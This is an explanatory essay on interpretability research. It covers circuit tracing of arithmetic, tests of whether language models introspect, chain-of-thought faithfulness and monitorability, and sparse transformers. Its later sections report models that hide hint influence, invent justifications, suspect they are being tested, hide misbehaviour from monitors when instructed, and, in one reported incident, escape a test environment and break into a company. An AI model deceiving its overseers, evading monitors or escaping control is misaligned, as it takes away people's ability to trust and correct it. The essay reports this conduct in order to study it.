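The circle for 100 would be enough to distinguish numbers below 100 if the model could read it exactly. Goodfire suspects that large circles are imprecise and that the small ones help separate neighbours such as 16, 17 and 18, but it considers this an open question.

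The model uses the same mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Goodfire tested this by moving the sum around the circles while Llama worked out which month comes sixteen months after August, and its answer changed. But Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect. The test shows that the circles can determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how much they do so in normal use. Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

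The two mechanisms are similar. Llama's circle for 10 does the same job as Haiku's last-digit path, and its imprecise circle for 100 resembles Haiku's rough estimate. Neither account includes a carried 1. Because the teams studied different models with different tools, the agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of the method.

### What the tracing can miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their examples do not show how often a model's workings are this easy to read. They believe that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

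Some of the gaps arise because the replacement does not reproduce the original model's activity exactly. The graph represents each difference as an error that nobody can interpret. Others arise from how the method handles attention layers, which move information from one token to another. The tracing copies the attention patterns from the original run and holds them fixed, so it cannot explain why the model drew on one token and not another.

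The tests are not fully independent of the graph either. When the researchers alter a feature, they hold the activity of earlier layers fixed, so some predicted effects are certain to appear. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, which could have contradicted the graph.

So the account of 36 + 59 may be incomplete, because the replacement could have missed a third path. But altering the two known paths affects the answer, which is more evidence than anyone has that the model carried the 1.

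### Stating preferences learned from examples

Arithmetic may be an unusually hard case for self-explanation, because a model can repeat the textbook method even if it used a different one. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) used a task where no text could supply the answer. It adapted the method of Jan Betley and colleagues, who had trained models to have tendencies such as risk-seeking or risk aversion and found that the models could report them. Plunkett and colleagues asked for something more exact, the weight a model gave to each attribute of an option, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people about homes.

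They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as floor area or ceiling height. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character. The training examples did not include the weights, and the models could not guess them from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

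After training, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute. The researchers asked the models to state the weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't work out the answer by rereading their choices.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
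| Estimated weights and weights the untrained model stated | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Estimated weights and weights the trained model stated | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at stating weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means GPT-4o's statements account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. This practice also improved the models' statements about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

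These results show that models can describe what drives some of their choices and that training helps, but not how the models do it. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. While learning to choose as Macbeth would, a model might also have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings. It could then state that fact without any access to the process that makes the choices.

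### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people could explain their choices better than an outsider could. Researchers can run a similar test on models, with a second model as the outsider. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can pass it. Models trained to predict their own responses to prompts did so better than other models could. The paper concludes that models have "privileged access" to some facts about themselves. But a model could predict its own response by computing that response internally and basing its prediction on the result. That would be real but limited self-knowledge, since it would reveal what the model will say but not why.

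Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for such an advantage in 21 openly available models and found no evidence of it. A language model gives every sentence a probability. If it gives "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table", it has in some sense learned the grammatical rule. The researchers also asked the models which sentences were grammatical. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The models judged grammar well, but their answers did not show this closer match.

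The two results are compatible. The models in *Looking Inward* were trained to predict their own behaviour, whereas Song and colleagues looked for an ability that had emerged without such training. They also asked about grammar, where models that learned from similar texts give similar answers, so self-knowledge adds little.

### Planting a concept in a model's activity

Another approach is to change something inside a model and see whether the model reports the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, which Anthropic first announced in October 2025. In one, Lindsey recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text, which left a list of numbers that stands for "all caps". He then told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activity,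 added the list to that activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a planted thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It did not report a planted thought when nothing had been added.

Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiments, succeeded about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. It missed concepts that were too weak, and strong ones could confuse it. For example, the concept of dust led it to report "a tiny speck", as if there were real dust.

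Naming the concept would not show that the model had noticed the injection, because adding a concept to a model's activity tends to make the model talk about it. Anthropic used this effect in 2024 to make a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. An answer therefore counted as a success only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, when the model could not yet have inferred the injection from what it had written.

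A model that always claimed to notice something would never miss an injection, so Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) subtracts each model's rate of false alarms on trials with no injection from its rate of correct reports. Opus 4 and 4.1 still scored higher than the other Claude models.

Even a correct report can include invented details. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and nobody can check whether anything in its activity corresponds to that description.

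In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into the model's answer about a crooked painting. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. But if he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it, a short story in which bread came up after the painting. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activity to decide whether it meant to say something. The invented reason resembles those given by the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen, so a model can use its internal states and confabulate in the same answer.

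Later studies have examined what the model detects, if anything. An injection might simply make it more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a test without yes-or-no answers in which a model still detected injections more often than chance. It also cites evidence that models often notice that something is unusual but make up what it is. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold a similar view. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that models' responses carry some information about which concept was planted, but it does not establish whether the same mechanism both detects and names a concept.

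### States that a model can put into words

If a model can report some of its internal states and not others, the two kinds might differ inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for that difference, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea from a neuroscience theory that most brain processing is unconscious and that people become aware of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many parts of the brain can use.

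Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity in a layer is likely to make the model say, either now or later in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for a word w is

score(w) = u · (J × h)

Here h is the activity in the layer. J is a table of how much a slight change in h changes the activity of the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. The list u contains the weights the model uses to turn final-layer activity into a score for w. Averaging over many texts picks out activity that the model could put into words in many situations, not just in the current text.

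The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the activity for soccer with the activity for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then divided the activity for each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part held only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. When the researchers also stopped the concept from getting back into the readable part, that rate fell to zero. A model can therefore hold a lot of information about a concept that it cannot report.

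The model can also use information without putting it into a form it can report. In one test, it correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the lens never showed the word "adjective" while the model read the passage. When the researchers asked the model what part of speech should come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens for the same passage.

This may explain Haiku's answer about 36 + 59. The features for a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 may be part of activity that the model cannot describe, so it describes the textbook method instead. The adjective test is consistent with this, but it involved a newer model and a different task. Not all arithmetic is hidden in this way. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones.

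The lens can detect only concepts that the model can express in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that some link between the lens and the model's words is to be expected, because they built the lens from effects on words. The comparison of 59% with 5% is more informative, because building the lens this way does not guarantee that the unreadable part will have so little effect.

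### What should count as introspection

Whether any of these results show introspection depends on the definition. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model that has just written a wild, rambling paragraph may conclude that its temperature is high. If the conclusion is right, it counts as introspection, because the temperature shaped the paragraph that led to it.

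*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anyone could read the paragraph and make the same guess. It would count a process as introspection only if the process gives more reliable information than an outsider could get using no more computation. In its experiments, models wrote factual or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged their own temperature. A request for a crazy sentence could lead a model to report a high temperature whatever the setting was.

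Lindsey's definition also excludes the temperature guess. He requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to draw on that state internally rather than through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate the activity for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. Lindsey instead asks whether the model notices an unusual thought, since a correct "yes" requires a step beyond producing the stimulated word. He admits that this evidence is indirect and that he did not demonstrate the last condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four conditions. It compares runs with identical text but different internal activity,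 and concludes that models process information about their states before answering and regulate how much of it they report.

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models do not introspect. Her first reason is that introspection needs someone who persists through it, whereas a conversation with a model is a series of separate computations that may take place in different data centres. She compares a model's use of "I" to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of self-examination although the character doesn't exist. Her second reason is that a person who feels pain cannot be mistaken about whose pain it is, but a model that judges its sampling temperature from a text could be judging a text that another model wrote. Her third reason is that the lightweight definition covers too much, because many systems monitor and regulate themselves. A laptop that slows down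 when its sensor detects overheating would come close to meeting it.

The second objection works against the temperature example but not against the planted concepts, since nothing in the text indicates what the researchers added. The first may be right about self-knowledge in the full human sense, but it matters less if we only want to know whether a model's explanation is faithful. A report can be accurate and depend on the right internal state whether or not the model has a lasting self. The model's account of carrying the 1 fails on any of these definitions because it isn't accurate.

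### Relying on what a model reports

Anyone who can chat with a model can easily ask it to explain itself, so Barez and colleagues see self-reports as a good source of ideas to test. But they consider these reports weak evidence, because models may contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question and may tend to agree with whatever the questioner suggests. A model trained to please its users might also give the explanation they want to hear.

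The researchers recommend checking each report against the model's workings. If, according to a report, a piece of information determined the answer, changing that information inside the model should change the answer. The Jacobian lens can also reveal information missing from a report. In a model that tended to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

Barez and colleagues add that a self-report can never establish that something is absent. Suppose a bank asks a language model whether it took an applicant's ethnicity into account, and the model answers no. That answer could be false even if the model has not learned to deceive, because most of its activity is not in a form it can report.

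## Written reasoning, and the pressure to make it less readable

The bank might learn more by reading the working that led to the decision. Many language models now write out such working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. A reasoning model may need its chain of thought to reach the answer, whereas Haiku explained 36 + 59 only after it had finished the sum, so its explanation could not have affected the answer.

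### Text that does part of the work

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before it writes the next token. Writing lets it store a result and use it later. To multiply 47 by 86, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then read both numbers back and add them to get 4,042.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing it. If someone alters 3,760 to 3,860 and the model then answers 4,142, it was relying on the written number. If it still answers 4,042, it either corrected the mistake or got the product some other way. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023, cutting chains of reasoning short and adding mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the answer's dependence on the text varied substantially from task to task.

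In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning. One example was that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The insertions changed the models' answers, so the written reasoning did influence what they said, but the models tended not to disclose this influence.

### Hints that change the answer

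A chain of thought can affect a model's answer and still leave out something else that affected it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by adding an opinion from a supposed expert. The models then chose that answer more often, but their reasoning did not mention the cause.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method on reasoning models in 2025. Suppose the researchers ask a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Saturn. The model correctly answers C. They ask again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, and the model switches to D. Its reasoning counts as faithful if the model writes that it is deferring to the professor, and unfaithful if it writes only that Saturn spins fastest. The researchers leave out questions on which the model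 keeps its first answer, because the hint had no visible effect.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often invented justifications for these answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). They mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, according to Young.

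Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. A judge model decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%, though the rate varied with the hint.

| Hint, if the suggested answer is D | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose D in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
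| "A Stanford professor believes the answer is D" | 53.9% |
| Data tags that list D as the answer | 69.9% |
| "The automated grader expects D" | 77.7% |
| "Someone got into the answer key without permission, and it says D" | 79.4% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. These figures do not show that reasoning became more faithful after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. The choice of judge also affects the rates. A second method, which began with a keyword search, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and it gave one model 99% when the judge gave it 68%.

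Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. A rough keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found no acknowledgement of the hint in either the chain or the answer in 11.8% of cases.

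### Leaving something out and making something up

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's calculation is spread over many units, so any account of it in sentences must leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced the whole text with three dots. In many of their settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60%. In those cases the model had therefore used the text, even though the text omitted the hint.

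They also asked models the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor reached almost 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two others. The chains rarely mentioned hints in data tags, however often the researchers asked. Sixteen attempts make a lenient test, though. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of the 16 would mention it about 89% of the time, but a person checking a decision usually has only the one chain that produced it.

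Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the written reasoning false, and they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But a doctor would want to know if a model had recommended a drug because the prompt mentioned the manufacturer's view.

### Training for correct answers alone

Reasoning models first learn to write from human text, so their reasoning starts out fairly readable. Reinforcement learning can make it less readable, since a reward for the right answer doesn't reward clarity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became "largely unintelligible". People given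 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

The researchers then trained for checkability. They added a verifier, a model that typically had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training, and taught it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They told the prover to be either "helpful", which meant writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", which meant writing wrong ones that do. The reward in their most effective version depended on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for that batch:

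- If V is zero or negative, the reward is −1.
- If V is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is V.
- If V is positive and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −V.

A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones, so it learned to catch subtler mistakes.

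Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method needed problems with known answers, and it worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or only a ten-thousandth of its size.

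Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate solution for people to check. This would reduce the accuracy lost by training the model to write solutions that are easy to check. But such a solution, like a mathematical proof, need not describe how the answer was found, so anyone who wanted to know what the model had considered would still have to read the original reasoning.

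### Clipped sentences and reasoning without words

The reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning often reads oddly. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published reasoning from the model o3 that used words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "overshadow" in unusual senses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes samples written in a telegraphic style. GPT-5.5 writes "Need follow weird instruction", and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol uses a line of symbols instead of prose. People can still follow most of this, but a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the meanings of words fixed.

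Other designs do part of the reasoning without words. In a looped model, the network's activity passes through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, which gives it more calculation per token without adding weights. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* explains that this "recurrent depth" allows a longer calculation without a written record of each step.

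Internal activity can also carry far more information than a word. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while internal activity made up of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 64,000 bits. In 2024 researchers at Meta tested Coconut, a method that feeds the network's final activity back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. It beat written reasoning on logic puzzles that required planning ahead, and used fewer steps, but did worse on school mathematics.

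Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI used looping in Astra. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. But a new design need not make reasoning harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a version that refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing it token by token. The new version wrote shorter chains of reasoning, but they were about as informative to monitors.

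### Measuring what a monitor can learn

Developers increasingly use a second model, called a monitor, to check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what the first model did and why. OpenAI's main score can be read as the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

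Some tests add a hint and check whether the monitor detects its influence. The score must allow for answers that would have been right without the hint, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out one way to do this. If a hint raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes with the hint are due to it. A monitor that attributes 30% of those successes to the hint has found 60% (0.3 / 0.5) of what it could be expected to find.

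Results from late 2025 were encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model rate whether a person could follow each chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on both. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

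OpenAI's tests also showed that longer chains of reasoning are generally easier to monitor. Inc. Russia notes that a fairly small model with a long chain can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for each request, so a company answering millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the larger model.

In March 2026, OpenAI found that models still struggled to control their reasoning text, even when told that someone was monitoring it. This was reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either.

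### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote empty or nearly empty chains, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length.

The gap remained in other tests. OpenAI added a patient's opinion to some health questions. This shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than Sol's, though. Across all the tests, a monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, while one that also saw the reasoning generally did worse on Astra.

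Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and still gave the right answer, so it can't have needed the text. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to manage tasks about ten times as long as earlier models can. OpenAI's tests indicate that Astra can sometimes hide misbehaviour from monitors when told to, though apparently not when the task requires written reasoning.

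OpenAI tries to keep the automated graders used in training from scoring a model's reasoning, because a grader that penalised suspicious thoughts could teach the model to keep acting on them without writing them down. The company is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. Keeping graders away is therefore not enough, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and training on answers alone can still change how a model reasons.

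OpenAI doubts that the new architecture caused the increase in control, and in September it was still looking for the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, finds that better text prediction in early training and some architecture changes help models reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, and in some trials models with more control were no better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

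### Whether to preserve it or stop relying on it

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for preserving readable reasoning. They accept that monitors will miss some misbehaviour, as all known methods of oversight do, and ask developers to consider how each design decision affects what monitors can read. The reasoning can be useful without recording every influence, because if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, a plan to misbehave has to appear in the text at some point.

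It can also be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model that does badly on a research task was unable to do it or chose not to. Written reasoning can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, and that suspicion makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. Exame reports that in one test, six OpenAI models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model.

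Some evidence suggests that monitoring works in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alarm at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the system examines actions and the network's internal activity as well as written reasoning, so the replay doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

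Sceptics think written reasoning is already too unreliable for monitoring, or soon will be. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year it very probably won't be good enough for the job developers now give it. Seeing the reasoning can even make a monitor less accurate. In a simulation by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The monitor may also have accepted a plausible justification for an action that it would otherwise have flagged.

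The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Korbak and colleagues never proposed relying on the written reasoning alone. An incriminating passage is a good reason to investigate, even if the model left other things out, but the absence of one is weak evidence of good behaviour, and it gets weaker as models do more reasoning without writing it down. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest for long, difficult tasks and weakest for harmful acts that a model can carry out without much thought.

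OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline, The Stack reported. The company says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but its September report did not specify the limit. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that greater capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. But a company that pays for longer, readable reasoning has higher costs than a rival that does not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI held back, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard, according to Fortune.

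## Building a language model that can be read

Besides monitoring what its models write, OpenAI has tried to make the network itself readable by training small language models in which almost every weight is zero. Neurons with several unrelated meanings make ordinary networks hard to read, and these models are meant to have fewer such neurons.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated features, which makes the network harder to read than if each neuron responded to just one, such as the colour red or a curve that faces left. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that they are common. The best-known explanation for them is superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern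 of activity across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

An example adapted from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons, A and B, could store five concepts. Each concept is a direction on a circle, and the five directions are evenly spaced. French is the pattern (1, 0), meaning that A is at 1 and B is at 0. Baseball is (0.31, 0.95), tax is (−0.81, 0.59), snow is (−0.81, −0.59) and poetry is (0.31, −0.95). To detect a concept, later parts of the network multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number in the concept's pattern and add the results. A French text then scores 1 for French, 0.31 for baseball and poetry, and −0.81 for tax and snow. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every score and sets negative results to zero, only French is left.

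The method fails when certain concepts occur together. For a French text about tax, the two patterns add up to (0.19, 0.59), which scores 0.19 for French, 0.19 for tax and 0.62 for baseball. After the subtraction, only baseball is left. But if each concept appears in one text in 100, independently of the others, only about one text in 1,000 contains two or more of them, so the network can store three extra concepts and make few mistakes. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze many features through a few numbers and recover them. When the features were rare enough, the networks switched abruptly to storing extra ones in superposition, in regular shapes like this pentagon.

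Neuron A's activation goes up for French, up a little for baseball and poetry, and down for tax and snow, so no single label fits it. The weights are just as hard to interpret, because a connection from A carries information about all five concepts.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, it might use two neurons to represent cats by (1, 1) and cars by (1, −1). The first neuron would respond to both concepts, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

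### Untangling a finished network

One response to superposition is to separate the concepts in a finished network with a sparse autoencoder, as Goodfire did with the Alzheimer's model. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that this approach had disappointed researchers by 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no religious connection. Lie detectors built from such features generally did no better than simpler methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for controlling models and detecting concepts in them.

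Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these methods hide complicated calculations behind a simpler description, so a circuit found this way may partly reflect the description rather than the model. They wanted circuits that a person could follow down to the individual weights.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

The OpenAI team trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. In the team's sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

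Training begins with a dense network. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in each layer's tables and sets the rest to zero, and it keeps fewer of them as training goes on. A weight that was zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons. The team also allowed only about a quarter of the neurons and channels to be active at once.

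To measure how readable the result was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the right choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, because a program adds to each differently. For each task, a search program looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The program switched off parts of the network by freezing each at its average activity, and kept a part only if the task needed it. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

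On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well. In the reverse test, the researchers switched off only the circuit, and the model did much worse at the task. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, at least when "switched off" means frozen at an average. Gao and colleagues accept that this is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

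### How the model closes a quotation

A piece of text in Python can open with either a single or a double quotation mark, but the closing mark must match. The circuit for matching the quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers, and an edge is a non-zero weight that joins two nodes.

The circuit begins in the first layer of neurons. One neuron detects opening quotation marks by becoming positive at any of them. Another records the type of mark by becoming positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.

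The second step is to carry this information to the end of the text, where the model has to write the closing mark. An attention head in a later layer does this. A head gives every earlier token a key and a value, and gives the current token a query. It then takes an average of the values in which each token's weight is

weight = e^(query × key) / (the sum of e^(query × key) over all tokens)

Here the detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value. Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. Since e⁵ is about 148, the opening mark gets 148 / 157, or 94%, of the attention. The head's output is therefore 0.94 if the opening mark is double and −0.94 if it is single. The last weights turn a positive output into a double mark and a negative output into a single mark.

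These numbers are invented, but the steps are the ones the researchers found, and their diagram shows the whole circuit. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes mean the same thing throughout the Python training data, while others also respond to something else. The explanation is therefore complete for closing quotations, but it does not cover everything these parts of the network do.

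### Counting brackets and predicting a mistake

In another task, the model has to decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. Lists are enclosed in square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end.

The model first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens so far, because its query is close to zero, and averages the marks. The result is a measure of how deeply nested the list is:

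depth signal = opening brackets so far / tokens so far

A second head compares the signal with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the signal is above it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket gives a signal of 0.1, so the model writes one closing bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2, so it writes two. Both answers are right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 2 / 40, or 0.05, and the model closes only one of the lists.

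Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, and the full model did make it. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list would raise the average and make the model write two closing brackets, which it did. Unlike KataGo's weakness, this one was found by reading the network, though on a far simpler task.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the error isn't limited to sparse models. This suggests that dense models may count brackets in a similar way, though other ways of counting might also become less accurate as a list gets longer.

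The bracket circuit is less self-contained than the one for quotations. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt they could have traced this circuit without knowing which task to look for. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third circuit tracks what a variable called "current" contains. The model seems to copy the variable's name onto the place where the program sets it, then search for the name to retrieve the contents. The researchers describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

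### What readability costs

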